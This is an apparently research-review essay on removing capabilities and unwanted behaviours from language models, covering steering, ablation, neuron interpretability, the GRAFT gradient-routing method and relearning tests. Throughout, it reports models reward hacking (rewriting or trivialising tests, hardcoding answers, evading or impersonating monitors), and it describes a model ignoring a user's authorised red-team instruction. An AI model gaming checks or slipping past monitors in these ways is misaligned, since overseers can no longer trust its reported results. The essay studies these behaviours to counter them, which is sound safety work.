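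The commenter's results with a random vector give reason for caution about tests of agentic behaviour in particular. At the stronger setting, the random vector barely affected truthfulness or the gaming of instructions, but the rate of leaking was 94% with it subtracted and 48% with it added, and nobody could explain why. At a third of that strength, the original vector still moved the murder rate from 54% to 88%, while the random one moved it only from 66% to 72%. An ablation might likewise change how often a model carries out a harmful plan merely by disturbing the model, so tests of ablation need random directions as controls, preferably many.

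These steering results don't show what deleting the direction would do. Steering pushes the model towards one end of the direction or the other, while projection sets the component along it to zero, which may correspond to neither grader. In a follow-up, the researchers built a vector for the difference between a human grader and no mention of a grader. Steering towards the human made the model behave better in the simulated scenarios, but steering away did not make it behave worse. Because the effects of steering were not symmetrical, researchers would have to measure the side effects of an ablation directly.

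### Backups, and where to cut

An ablation can also fail because other parts of the network do the same job. Suppose two components each add 2 to a score, and the model acts when the score is above 1. If either one is deleted, the score is still 2 and the model still acts. A researcher who tests components one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although deleting both would stop the behaviour. This kind of redundancy could explain the 456 failed patches in the maze.

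Compensation differs slightly in that a later component changes its output because an earlier one has stopped contributing. Most language models have a simple form of it built in, since they rescale the residual vector to a standard length before each component reads it. In the earlier example, with a standard length of 1, the vector before the cut goes from (3, 4) to (0.6, 0.8), and the useful feature reads 1. After the cut, (0, 4) becomes (0, 1), and the feature reads 0.8, a loss of 20% compared with 36% without rescaling. But rescaling also strengthens unwanted features. Anything along the second axis grows from 0.8 to 1, including any other part of the machinery for pursuing goals that lies there.

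How researchers locate a capability also affects how well its removal works. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2025) compared methods of choosing which components to train when changing or removing facts. Some methods pick components mainly by their effect on the model's output. Others look for a mechanism with recognisable intermediate steps, such as the part of the network that works like a lookup table when the model recalls a fact. Changes to the lookup table held up better when the question's format changed, resisted relearning better and had fewer side effects. The tests covered sports facts and a standard set of other facts, across several models.

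A likely reason is that many components affect an answer only by passing it along. If training blocks one of them, the fact is still in the model and can reach the output another way. Similarly, a search for the components that most affect an agent's tool calls might find the ones that format the command, and deleting those would leave a model that plans as before but gets the syntax wrong. Guo and colleagues could target a specific mechanism because researchers already partly understood how models recall facts, but no one has an equivalent account of how a model pursues a goal.

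Prenkaj and colleagues deliberately intervene in the last few layers, where the model is about to express facts. They note that earlier work traced the retrieval of facts to the middle layers. Small added networks read the residual stream at each token and multiply selected entries by gate values between 0 and 1. Training pushes these values towards 0 on text the model should forget and towards 1 on everything else. In their tests, the gate values averaged 0.01–0.06 on the text to be forgotten and 0.79–0.85 on the rest. On a benchmark of adversarial questions designed to extract the forgotten facts, the model recalled 5.2%, compared with 25% for the best competing method.

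Prenkaj and colleagues take this to mean that the knowledge is gone. But their method leaves every original parameter unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can remove the gates and get the old model back. Gates might suit a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but they would be little use for a model that anyone can download. They are also a poor guide to where the knowledge was. The training objective depends only on the average gate value, so, as Prenkaj and colleagues acknowledge, two sets of gates can score equally well while suppressing different entries.

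### Neurons with one job

Deleting a capability would be easier if individual neurons were easy to interpret. For years, most researchers thought they were not, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The standard explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. The field turned to probes and SAEs because of this problem.

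In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a misreading. Much of the classic evidence for hopelessly mixed neurons came from the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model. Cammarata attributes that evidence to flaws in the model's architecture and weak tools for studying it. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change to the model's size or data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. In language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. The essay presents these claims as a working hypothesis.

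Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a compatible result at Anthropic in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

This makes the parts of a model much easier to interpret, but one of their examples shows why it may not make capabilities easy to remove. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both when the model names the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's role is easy to understand, but a developer who deleted it to remove knowledge of hacking would also weaken the model's knowledge of the Bible.

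A capability may also depend on many neurons, even when each neuron's role is clear. Shone and Dunlap found they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get even a single fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe neurons as sparse, meaning that few matter at a time. They kept only the most active neurons on each token and set the others to zero. In one 35-billion-parameter model, keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for a token raised the loss by just 2.9%.

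inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same test to 23 models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needs on each token fell with size, from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number rose, and the largest model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. These figures are for predicting text in general, so they don't say how many neurons a particular capability needs. But they do suggest that the models most worth making safe will also have the most neurons to search through at every step.

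In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, and found that these neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. A researcher could use a similar method to find neurons that seem to serve planning, delete them as a group, and compare the damage with the effect of deleting random neurons that are equally active. Because the neurons have descriptions, the researcher could also predict some of the side effects of deleting them.

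## Has gradient routing removed unwanted behaviour learned from rewards?

If developers could choose where in a model a behaviour is learned, they wouldn't have to search the finished model for the parameters that produce it. Reinforcement learning suits this well, because the model learns from its own attempts at tasks, and a developer can label each attempt before it changes any parameters. The reinforcement learning experiments are also more relevant to agency than the work on virology and Spanish, because they try to remove behaviour rather than knowledge.

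Cloud and colleagues made an early attempt in 2024, training a network of only 273,000 parameters as an agent on a 5×5 grid. Each episode began with two target squares, Diamond and Ghost, in random positions, and ended when the agent reached one of them or had made 32 moves. The researchers wanted the agent to go to Diamond. Each target square was under oversight with a fixed probability, and the agent could see which squares were. If the agent reached a square under oversight, the researchers could check which one it was. Otherwise they knew only that it had reached one of the two. No reward function can specify the right behaviour here, because unobserved visits to Diamond and Ghost must receive the same reward.

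The agent had two modules and a gate that mixed their outputs:

output = Γ × (Diamond module) + (1 − Γ) × (Ghost module)

The gate computed Γ, a number between 0 and 1, from the state of the grid. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching either the Diamond or the Ghost square. When it reached one of them under oversight, the researchers updated only that square's module and trained the gate to favour that module. Episodes without oversight updated the whole network. After training, the researchers fixed Γ at 1, which removed the Ghost module's contribution.

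The agent then headed for Diamond even when neither square was under oversight. It learned something useful with oversight as low as 1%, and with 5% it did about as well as the alternatives with 30%. One alternative punished the agent for observed visits to Ghost, which taught it to avoid Ghost when observed but to go there when Ghost was nearer and unobserved. Another trained the agent only on observed episodes, but below 40% oversight that agent never learned to take the shortest route to Diamond, however long it trained.

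Deleting the Ghost module removed the agent's attraction to Ghost but didn't make the agent avoid it. The agent almost never set out for Ghost, but if Ghost lay on the shortest path to Diamond, the agent walked into Ghost and the episode ended. The agent also kept its general ability to reach a goal, because the Diamond module had learned navigation separately.

### When a penalty teaches evasion

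Reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend, poses the same problem in language models. For example, a coding model might rewrite the tests meant to check its work. To catch this, developers use monitors, which can be simple programs or other language models, to read each attempt and flag the ones that look like cheating.

No monitor catches all cheating, so when training lowers the reward only for flagged attempts, undetected cheating still earns full reward and becomes more common. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) points out that a monitor that is useful early in training may miss the hacking that emerges later. It cites models that learned to cheat too subtly for a judge to notice, and others that learned to impersonate the judge.

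In October 2026, Ward and colleagues proposed a different use for the monitor. In their method, GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning), the monitor determines only which parameters an attempt can update. A flagged hack keeps its full reward, so the model has no incentive to hide it. After training, the developer deletes the parameters that learned from flagged hacks.

### GRAFT step by step

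GRAFT freezes an ordinary trained model and adds two adapters, called retain and forget, to the MLP in every layer. Each is a small group of extra neurons whose output weights start at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as before. In an 8-billion-parameter model, each adapter had 64 neurons per layer, and together they increased the parameter count by about 0.7%.

In each training step, the model first attempts a batch of tasks several times each, with both adapters on. It also attempts some tasks from a separate "anchor" environment with the forget adapter off. Ideally, this environment offers no way to cheat. The monitor then flags the hacks it detects among the attempts made with both adapters on.

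Next, the algorithm calculates an advantage for each attempt, which determines how strongly the update will make that attempt more or less likely. GRAFT builds on a common method, GRPO, in which the advantage is the attempt's reward minus the average for its group (the attempts at the same task), divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRAFT makes one change, which is to leave flagged attempts out of the average:

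advantage = (reward − average reward of unflagged attempts) / standard deviation of all rewards

A group of four attempts shows why. To keep the numbers simple, the table omits the division.

| Attempt | Reward | Ordinary advantage | GRAFT advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged hack | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Flagged hack | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Honest success | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Honest failure | 0 | −0.75 | −0.5 |

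The retain adapter learns only from the two honest attempts. Their ordinary advantages add up to −0.5, so training would, on balance, push the adapter away from its current behaviour. Ward and colleagues found that this made the deployed model unstable. With the changed average, the two advantages add up to zero.

The algorithm then computes a separate gradient for each adapter. Unflagged attempts contribute to both gradients. Flagged attempts contribute only to the forget adapter's gradient, where they count double, and anchor attempts contribute only to the retain adapter's. The optimizer then updates both adapters, using the adjustment to Adam that keeps it from cancelling this weighting. When training ends, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

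The doubling is needed because a flagged attempt updates only half of the new parameters. Without it, the model would learn flagged hacks more slowly than unflagged ones, so the monitor would influence which hacks the model preferred. GRAFT is meant to avoid this.

Like the retain examples in SGTM, the anchor attempts train the model without the part that will be removed before deployment. Without these attempts, nothing would directly check that the deployed version produces sensible output.

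The team also tried LoRA, a common kind of adapter that adds a correction to an existing weight matrix, and found that it separated the behaviours less well. Their explanation resembles the two-weight toy model. Two corrections to the same matrix add together, so if each could be any matrix, training on an unflagged attempt would change both in the same way. LoRA corrections are more restricted than that, but the team expects a weaker version of the effect to make the two adapters grow alike. Extra neurons have their own input and output weights, which leaves them freer to specialise.

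### An arithmetic game with editable tests

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and the number game Countdown. The model had to combine a few given integers to make a target, using each one once. It returned two pieces of code, its answer and the function that tests the answer, and earned full reward if the answer passed the test it returned.

This meant the model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, deleting the check that it had used each number once, or substituting an easier problem. The monitor caught every test that always passed, but no other hacks. Before the experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the model on examples that made it try hacks, so it began with a hack rate of 4.7%.

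With no countermeasure, the model learned to use trivial tests on most attempts, and training collapsed in two of three runs. With a penalty for flagged attempts, it stopped using trivial tests but deleted the number check on about 26% of attempts. The size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who saw only the monitor's results would have thought this model was honest.

With GRAFT, the model used trivial tests on up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were on. Deleting the forget adapter reduced hacking of every kind to 1.6%, averaged over eight runs. On a version of the game that left no way to cheat, the deployed model solved roughly 16 percentage points more problems than the model it started from. (An appendix gives 79.2% against 60.2% for task performance, a gap of 19 points.)

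Two controls help explain this result. When the team trained both adapters on everything and then deleted one, the model solved as many problems as it did with routing but hacked on roughly 22% of attempts, so routing caused most of the reduction in hacking. When they trained only in the anchor environment, a set of ordinary programming problems, the model did not learn to hack but improved only slightly at Countdown.

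GRAFT also beat two methods that encourage cheating during training. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to cheat and removes it afterwards, on the theory that a model that cheats because of the instruction is less likely to learn to cheat without it. Preventative steering uses a vector added to the activations instead of an instruction. Both methods reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. But in a variant where only half of the prompts allowed cheating, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT on both honesty and problem-solving, and it needs no extra parameters and no monitor during training.

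### Did the forget adapter learn one trick?

Ward and colleagues tested the trained model on two other sets of programming problems, rewritten so that the model again had to return both a solution and the tests.

| Model | HumanEval: hacked | HumanEval: solved | LeetCode: hacked | LeetCode: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.4% | 60.5% | 11.5% | 28.7% |
| GRAFT, both adapters | 8.7% | 67.0% | 39.6% | 27.2% |
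| GRAFT, forget adapter deleted | 1.2% | 68.9% | 9.9% | 31.3% |

On LeetCode, the model with both adapters mostly cheated by writing the visible tests' expected answers into its solution. This is impossible in Countdown, where each problem is a single case. So the forget adapter had learned something broader than how to write a trivial test, perhaps a general tendency to pass by any available means. This is the paper's most encouraging result for anyone who hopes to route a broad disposition from a few labelled examples.

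However, the habit persisted in only one of five other prompts that differed more from those in training. In that prompt, the model could see the tests but not edit them. In the other four, the model with both adapters hacked about as often as the original model, and deleting the forget adapter lowered performance by 3 to 7 points.

The deployed model in the bottom row still hacked on 9.9% of LeetCode problems, because the frozen model was already hacking before GRAFT began.

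### Bananas and blind spots

The same team built six toy environments for a model with 135 million parameters. In one, the model answered simple questions such as "What color is a banana?" and earned 1 point for the right answer. On questions about colour, it also earned 0.1 points for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The monitor flagged all of these words except "indeed". When trained with penalties for flagged answers, the model learned to say "indeed" consistently. The other environments rewarded behaviour such as flattery, repeating a phrase too often, and copying out a list instead of sorting it.

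Across all six, models trained with penalties still cheated, almost always in ways the monitor missed. Filtering, which here means not training on flagged attempts, had the same result. Models trained with GRAFT cheated in both detectable and undetectable ways while both adapters were on, as if there were no monitor. After deletion, they cheated less than models trained with any other method. They also did better at the intended task than before training, though often not as well as the models trained with penalties.

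This time, the team used the same tasks for the anchor attempts, with a penalty for flagged cheating, because they found it hard to design separate clean environments that such a weak model could learn from. The deployed model therefore had some exposure to the monitor, but only on a fifth of the attempts. Leaving out anchoring had made no significant difference in Countdown, but here it reduced performance almost to zero in two toy environments and below the untrained model's in a third.

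GRAFT often still reduced hacking considerably when the monitor was set to flag only 10% of the cheating it could recognise, and it left less hacking than penalties did at every level of monitoring.

The results depended more on which hacks the monitor missed than on how many. In an environment about adding numbers, the monitor normally flagged "indeed" and missed answers with only the other three words. When the team reversed this, so that the monitor missed "indeed", the GRAFT model cheated about 60% of the time. The same reversal did little harm in two other environments, where the monitor could still catch a substantial share of the cheating. A developer cannot easily tell which case applies, because that requires seeing the hacks the monitor misses.

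### Learning from agents that cheat

The largest experiment is also the closest to a working agent. Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, this time without rewards, to imitate recorded attempts by frontier models at command-line programming tasks. In half of the records, the agent passed by subverting the task. The team labelled a random fifth of these cheating records and left the rest mixed in with the honest ones, so about 44% of the unlabelled records also showed cheating. The labelled records updated only the forget adapter. Most of the unlabelled records updated both adapters, and a random 1% served as anchors.

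They then gave each model 99 new tasks with weaknesses in the grading. Each model had up to 64 turns per task, and another language model judged whether it had cheated. In half the tests, the prompt told the model to look for a way to pass without doing the work.

With that prompt, the GRAFT model cheated on none of the 99 tasks. A model trained on data with every cheating record removed cheated on roughly 30%, as did the original model. The GRAFT model also solved as many tasks honestly as the model trained on filtered data. When the team trained both adapters on all the data and deleted one, the model cheated on roughly 80% of tasks, so routing was again responsible for the drop in cheating.

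Without the prompt, the methods are hard to tell apart. Nearly all of them cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, including the version without routing, which also solved more tasks honestly than GRAFT did. The team trained each model only once, and 99 tasks is a small test. Even the result of zero cheating could reflect a true rate of about 3%, since a model that cheated that often would have a 5% chance of cheating on none of the 99 tasks.

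The zero is also surprising because the deployed model is the original model plus the retain adapter, and the original model cheated on about 30% of tasks with this prompt. Deleting the forget adapter can't have removed that tendency, because it was there before the adapter existed. The retain adapter must have learned something that suppresses it. Training on honest examples alone must not teach this, because the filtered model didn't learn it.

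The two adapters may have worked against each other. The forget adapter pushed the model towards cheating throughout training, so the retain adapter would have had to push back to imitate the honest records. Deleting the forget adapter would then leave only the push towards honesty. If this guess is right, GRAFT produced its best result partly by adding a disposition towards honesty rather than removing one towards cheating.

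### Why would undetected hacks disappear?

GRAFT's advantage over filtering must come from the forget adapter, because the retain adapter, like a filtered model, still learns from the hacks that the monitor misses. The retain adapter never learns from flagged hacks, but missed hacks earn high rewards and update both adapters. When Ward and colleagues filtered out flagged attempts in the toy environments, the models learned the undetected hacks. The team suggests three ways the forget adapter might help.

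The simplest explanation is that the model never discovers the undetected hacks. In Countdown, a trivial test already earns full reward, so a model that has learned to write one gains nothing by deleting the number check instead. Penalties remove the easy hack and give the model a reason to look for others. The explanation fits Countdown, where the undetected hacks never became common, but it doesn't account for the imitation experiment, where the hacks were in the data whatever the model did, or the toy environments where models produced undetected hacks throughout training.

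Another explanation is an effect called inoculation. If the forget adapter has already made an undetected hack likely, the model has little left to learn from it, so the update to the retain adapter is small. In reinforcement learning, the model also produces a more likely hack more often, which offsets some of the benefit.

The third is absorption, which Ward and colleagues define more narrowly than earlier work did. They use the term only when a smaller share of each update goes to the retain adapter, and they count the smaller error on unlabelled examples as inoculation. By that definition, the two-weight toy model shows only inoculation, because its two weights always receive equal updates.

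Multiplying weights together makes the split of learning between retain and forget weights uneven. Suppose a model predicts *pq* + *rs*, where *p* and *q* are retain weights, both 0.1, and *r* and *s* are forget weights, both 0.8. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the weight it is multiplied by, so the same error changes *r* eight times as much as *p*. A neuron's input and output weights multiply in roughly this way, so most of the learning could go to a feature that is already strong in the forget adapter.

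Inoculation and absorption would lead to different results, but there is little evidence for either. If inoculation alone explained the benefit, a forget adapter trained in advance should work as well as GRAFT. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) proposes methods in which developers train an adapter only on examples of the bad trait, then keep it on during the main training. When Ward and colleagues tried a version in the imitation experiment, GRAFT did better, which suggests that it helps to keep training the adapter alongside the rest of the model. But they compared only one training run of each. In support of absorption, Shilov and colleagues had found that gradients from unlabelled Spanish mostly changed the forget part of their model. Ward and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in their toy environments and did not find a strong one.

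The three explanations have different implications for removing agency. If GRAFT works mainly by giving the model no reason to look for other hacks, it protects only against substitutes for the flagged behaviour, and only while the flagged behaviour earns as much reward as they do. That would be little help with a tendency such as seeking power, because a model that gains power in one way can still benefit from seeking it in others. Inoculation and absorption would be more useful, since they would apply to any unlabelled behaviour that shares features with the labelled behaviour.

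### Where it breaks down

GRAFT cannot teach a model to do something it never tries. In the environment that rewarded copying a list instead of sorting it, half of the prompts normally included an instruction about the format of the answer, and copying earned no reward on those prompts. When the team replaced the instruction with a subtler cue, the model no longer distinguished these prompts from the others and tried to cheat on all of them. Because it never sorted a list, training had no honest attempts to reward. Penalties did slightly better here because they gave the model an incentive to try sorting.

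Removing the forget adapter also removes any legitimate skill it learned from unflagged attempts. In some toy environments, the deployed model's hacking fell only after the reward had levelled off, so a developer who stopped training at that point would have deployed a model that still cheated.

Clean anchor environments may be hard to find too, because developers often don't know which of their environments allow cheating. Ward and colleagues suggest using easier tasks, which people can check more thoroughly. The method still worked in their toy and imitation experiments, even though the anchors were not perfectly clean. In reinforcement learning, however, a hack rewarded during anchoring could spread through the one adapter that stays.

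The design of the experiments also favoured GRAFT. The team chose environments and monitors in which penalties were known to backfire, and did not measure how often this happens in practice. The monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments were simple rules with simple blind spots, whereas a company would probably use a language model. Each task in those experiments was a single exchange. The only test with many turns used imitation, with labels missing at random.

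### Can developers do without the monitor?

Even a weak monitor may be hard to build for a tendency as broad as agency. In a forum post that Ward and colleagues mention as concurrent work, an independent researcher tried using a steering vector instead of a monitor. The researcher made the vector from about 20 pairs of cheating and honest solutions to programming problems, and used it to decide which of Qwen3-4B's attempts to route. The model could cheat by overwriting the function that graded it.

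In the first test, the hacking rate was 0% after deletion, compared with 32% without routing, but a vector made from sentences about vampires and werewolves worked just as well. To save time, the researcher had mixed in ready-made hacks from another source, and almost any meaningful direction could be used to separate these from the model's own writing. Without the ready-made hacks, no steering vector was accurate enough to use for routing. Even a direction fitted to the true labels scored only 0.69 out of 1 on a measure that emphasises avoiding false alarms.

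The researcher then dropped routing and used the contrast between honest and cheating solutions only to set the adapters' starting weights, with opposite signs in each, hoping that hacks would accumulate in the adapter that started out closer to hacking. The trained model hacked 52.9% of the time, and deleting that adapter reduced this to 19.5%. When the signs were reversed, the model hacked about 22% of the time after the deletion. This small difference suggests that the starting direction contributed little, and that much of the reduction came from deleting half of what the model had learned. The researcher treats the difference as a real effect of the sign, but the tests used only 32 prompts.

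In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) restrict the directions in which training can move the parameters, instead of sorting the attempts. They found that the direction of the updates changes much more in runs where a model learns to hack than in clean runs, so they project each gradient onto a small set of directions taken from clean training. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, this delayed hacking and preserved more of the model's ability. Delaying hacking is a weaker result than GRAFT's, and the method doesn't confine hacking to parameters that can be deleted afterwards.

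Subtracting a cheating direction while a finished model runs needs no special training. *Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a thesis from the University of California, San Diego, tested this on 103 programming tasks. Applying the subtraction throughout cut cheating from 7.8% of tasks (about eight) to 1.0% (one), but honest solutions also fell from 23.3% to 13.5%, a loss of about ten. The direction was spread across layers, and suppressing it required changing several at once. GRAFT avoids the search for which layers to change because the developer decides in advance where most of the hacking will go.

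### A habit or agency?

GRAFT stopped the models from taking shortcuts but left them as agentic as before. The 8-billion-parameter model became better at Countdown, and the 32-billion-parameter one still worked through programming tasks over many turns, choosing commands and reacting to the results. If anything, without the shortcuts, their behaviour was more closely organised around the intended task.

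The deletion left the model less likely to cheat than it would otherwise have been after training with a faulty reward. It did not remove the capability to cheat, which the deployed model still used on some LeetCode problems.

The model that never cheated, even when told to, is harder to classify. The prompt described it as an authorised tester in an isolated environment, whose job was to find weaknesses in the grading. It was told not to solve the task normally, and to stop and report if it found no weakness. Ward and colleagues read the transcripts and report that the model never looked for weaknesses and always tried to solve the task honestly. They note that this may be undesirable, because the model did not follow the user's instructions, and they present the result only as evidence that GRAFT can reduce a propensity.

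They are right to be wary of it, because companies need people and programs to look for holes in their tests, and a model that ignores such a request is a worse tool. The model is also no less agentic, since it pursued a goal for many turns, though that goal came from its training rather than the prompt. The goal was harmless here, but a model that sticks to what it learned in training regardless of what its users say is close to what worries safety researchers about acquired goals. The model may have become averse to cheating in particular, or it may have become worse at following unusual instructions. Asking it to do something equally odd but innocent, such as solving half of a task and describing the rest, would help to distinguish the two.

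Using GRAFT on agency would run into the problem of the unsorted lists. The method needs attempts that show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one, such as honest solutions to Countdown, because the retain adapter learns from them. But if the monitor flagged every attempt in which the model pursued a goal, it would flag nearly every successful attempt. The retain adapter would be left with failures and whatever it learned from the anchor environment. The frozen model underneath would also keep all its original agency.

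GRAFT is better suited to tendencies that accompany the pursuit of a goal but aren't needed for the task, such as picking up useless keys in the maze. A monitor could flag the runs in which the model picked up a key it didn't need, and the retain adapter could learn from the many successful runs in which it didn't. The same approach might work for agents that acquire more permissions than they need or keep working after a user tells them to stop, provided the tendency arises during the training that GRAFT controls.

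## Do removed capabilities stay removed?

A capability removed by ablation can return in three ways. Someone can retrain the model on the removed material. The model can rebuild the capability from general ability, if training on other subjects has already given it most of what the capability requires. Or people can supply the missing part from outside the weights, through prompts, documents and software. Retraining is the obvious worry for knowledge such as virology, but the other two may matter more for agency, because later training often rewards pursuing goals and ordinary prompts contain many goals.

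### Retraining on the removed material

In a relearning test, researchers retrain an edited model on some of the removed material and measure how fast the capability returns. If the edited model learns it much faster than a model that never had it, the edit probably hid the capability instead of removing it.

In early tests of methods that edit a finished model, the suppressed capabilities returned with little further training, according to a summary in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026). Lo and colleagues (2024) studied pruning, which is ablation made permanent, and Deeb and Roger (2024) studied post-hoc unlearning. Shilov and colleagues list other ways researchers have recovered supposedly unlearned material, including adversarial prompts, rephrased questions and training on unrelated tasks.

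Shilov and colleagues used their Wikipedia models to test relearning after SGTM. They retrained every parameter on equal amounts of biology and other text until the loss on biology matched that of an ordinary model trained on everything.

| How the biology was removed | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU (post-hoc unlearning) | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
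| SGTM | 92 million |

The Wikipedia dataset contains roughly 137 million tokens of biology. Relearning biology took about two-thirds of that amount of training text for the SGTM model and about a tenth for the RMU model. By this measure, SGTM's removal was as durable as leaving all the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment out of the training data.

A badly damaged model would also relearn slowly, whatever it had forgotten, and the SGTM model had slightly worse general knowledge than the filtered models. To check for this, Shilov and colleagues retrained earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, whose general knowledge was no better than the SGTM model's. The SGTM model recovered in about the same number of steps as the weakly filtered one, so general damage does not explain its resistance to relearning.

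In the same check, the SGTM model's loss on biology at first fell faster than the weakly filtered model's, and the two curves merged only later. Shilov and colleagues infer that the method had erased some of the biology only superficially. This matters because their endpoint was full recovery, and someone who wanted only a usable capability might be satisfied much earlier.

Roland and colleagues instead retrained each model on a fixed amount of the removed material and measured how far it recovered. For each domain they used about half a million tokens, or 1.3% of what their 800-million-parameter model would normally have read in that domain. They trained on this sample repeatedly and kept the best result. GRAM and data filtering held up about equally well. MaxEnt, a post-hoc method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the forget text, lost most of its effect.

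They ran a similar test on their 26-million-parameter story model, using 128 short passages per topic. In these compute ratios, 1 means as good as a model trained on everything:

| Method | Removed topics before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's result depends on how much of the sensitive text reaches the shared core. When Roland and colleagues let the core learn from all of it, the ratio after retraining was 0.97, compared with 0.78 when the core learned from none. A developer who loosens the routing to get a better general model therefore also makes the removal easier to undo.

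Larger models recovered less, but this may not mean that removal would last better in frontier systems, because the retraining sample stayed the same size while the training data grew. The sample of half a million tokens equaled about a fifth of the virology text in the full training set for the 50-million-parameter model, and about 0.2% for the 5-billion-parameter model. Roland and colleagues say they would expect this trend from a fixed sample, and that an adversary with much more data should be able to restore part of the capability even in a filtered model.

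### Learning a skill without its examples

Relearning tests show how much of a removed capability is still in the weights, but a model can also partly learn a capability without any examples of it. Marosi and Antal measured how much models learn this way, mainly in chess. They trained models of 9.7 million to 3 billion parameters on games from the website Lichess, with each move as one token. They withheld the skill of getting out of check. A player whose king is under attack must move it to safety, capture the attacker or block the attack. Players are in check in about 7% of positions.

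The researchers left every move in the text but excluded replies to check from the loss, so the models read these moves without being trained to predict them. They then compared models with the same background loss, which is the loss on all other moves. This separates the effect of excluding the replies from differences in general progress.

A 64-million-parameter model trained this way gave 48% of its probability to moves that would have been legal if the king were not in check, compared with 2% for a normally trained model. But when the researchers considered only legal replies, the two models performed almost equally well. The first model's most probable legal reply matched the human's move in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for the normal model and 30% for chance.

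That model had read replies to check, so Marosi and Antal trained others only on games without checks. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the human's move first among the legal replies 65–68% of the time, compared with 68–71% for normal models. A harder test used pairs of positions and two moves, one legal only in the first position and the other legal only in the second. A model that ignored the board could never get both right. The smallest model trained without checks preferred the legal move in both positions in 65% of pairs, and the largest, with 163 million parameters, did so in 78%, compared with 93–97% for normal models.

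So the models had learned a good deal about how to answer checks from games that contained none. They mostly lacked the rule that a check must be answered. When the researchers put the missing replies back into the loss of the 64-million-parameter model, training on the first million tokens shifted a third of its probability away from moves that ignored the check but did not change its ranking of the legal replies.

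Marosi and Antal also derived how much a partial filter should hold a skill back. If training keeps a fraction *f* of the skill's examples, then at a given background loss

odds(*f*) = *f* × odds(1) + (1 − *f*) × odds(0)

Here odds(1) and odds(0) are the odds of a legal reply for a model that kept all the examples and for one that kept none. Write τ for the contribution of the rest of the training data, as a fraction of what the skill's own examples contribute. The odds of the partly filtered model are then those of the fully trained model multiplied by

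(*f* + τ) / (1 + τ)

In chess, τ fell from about 0.155 early in training to about 0.015 later. A model with none of the examples (*f* = 0) therefore had about 13% of the normal model's odds early on and about 1.4% later. General training kept helping with the skill, but the skill's own examples helped the normal model more, so the gap between the two models widened.

This formula accurately predicted the results of partial filtering in chess, and it worked for a 7-billion-parameter language model's knowledge of capital cities. For the other skills tested (the board game Othello, chemical notation, nested brackets and English grammar), it needed parameters fitted to the results, so the general pattern is better supported than the exact equation.

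### What it costs to bring a skill back

Marosi and Antal restored the withheld examples at different points in training and counted the tokens a model needed to reach a fixed level of skill. Starting from the most advanced checkpoints, the chess models needed at most 0.10–0.78% of the tokens that a new model of the same size would need. Including a short warm-up that contained none of the withheld examples raises the share to 3.1–7.5%.

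To test whether a well-trained network simply learns anything faster than a new one, the researchers made a control rule by scrambling the move labels. In every check position, the right answer was the move that the scrambling assigned to the true reply. New models learned the true and scrambled rules at almost the same speed, within a factor of 1.06. Models with general chess training but no training on check needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the scrambled rule as the true one. General training had therefore prepared them for replying to check in particular.

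Restoring a removed skill also took a smaller share of the original tokens as the models improved. Marosi and Antal predicted this share from how far a normally trained model with the same background loss had passed the target level. They measured this lead in logits, where one logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Each additional logit cut the share roughly tenfold in chess and web text and fourfold in chemical notation. In chess or web text, a skill that took 5% of the original tokens to restore at one checkpoint would take about 0.5% at a later checkpoint where a normally trained model was one logit stronger.

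An ordinary test of a skill would not reveal how much training an ablated model needs to regain it. Two ablated models could fail the test equally badly even though one could pass after a few more minutes of training. Among models that scored near the floor, the current score correctly predicted which of two models would need more training 53% of the time, barely better than chance, while the logit measure was right 85% of the time.

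The team also trained larger language models, with 7 billion parameters, without learning signals for statements about countries' capitals, then restored the signals. Starting from the last checkpoint, two of these models reached the target level with 1.8% and 1.1% of the tokens needed from scratch. Starting from checkpoints about two-thirds of the way through training, they needed 11% and 12%, and from the three earliest checkpoints they did not reach it. Learning a scrambled assignment of capitals to countries took 12 times as many tokens as learning the true one.

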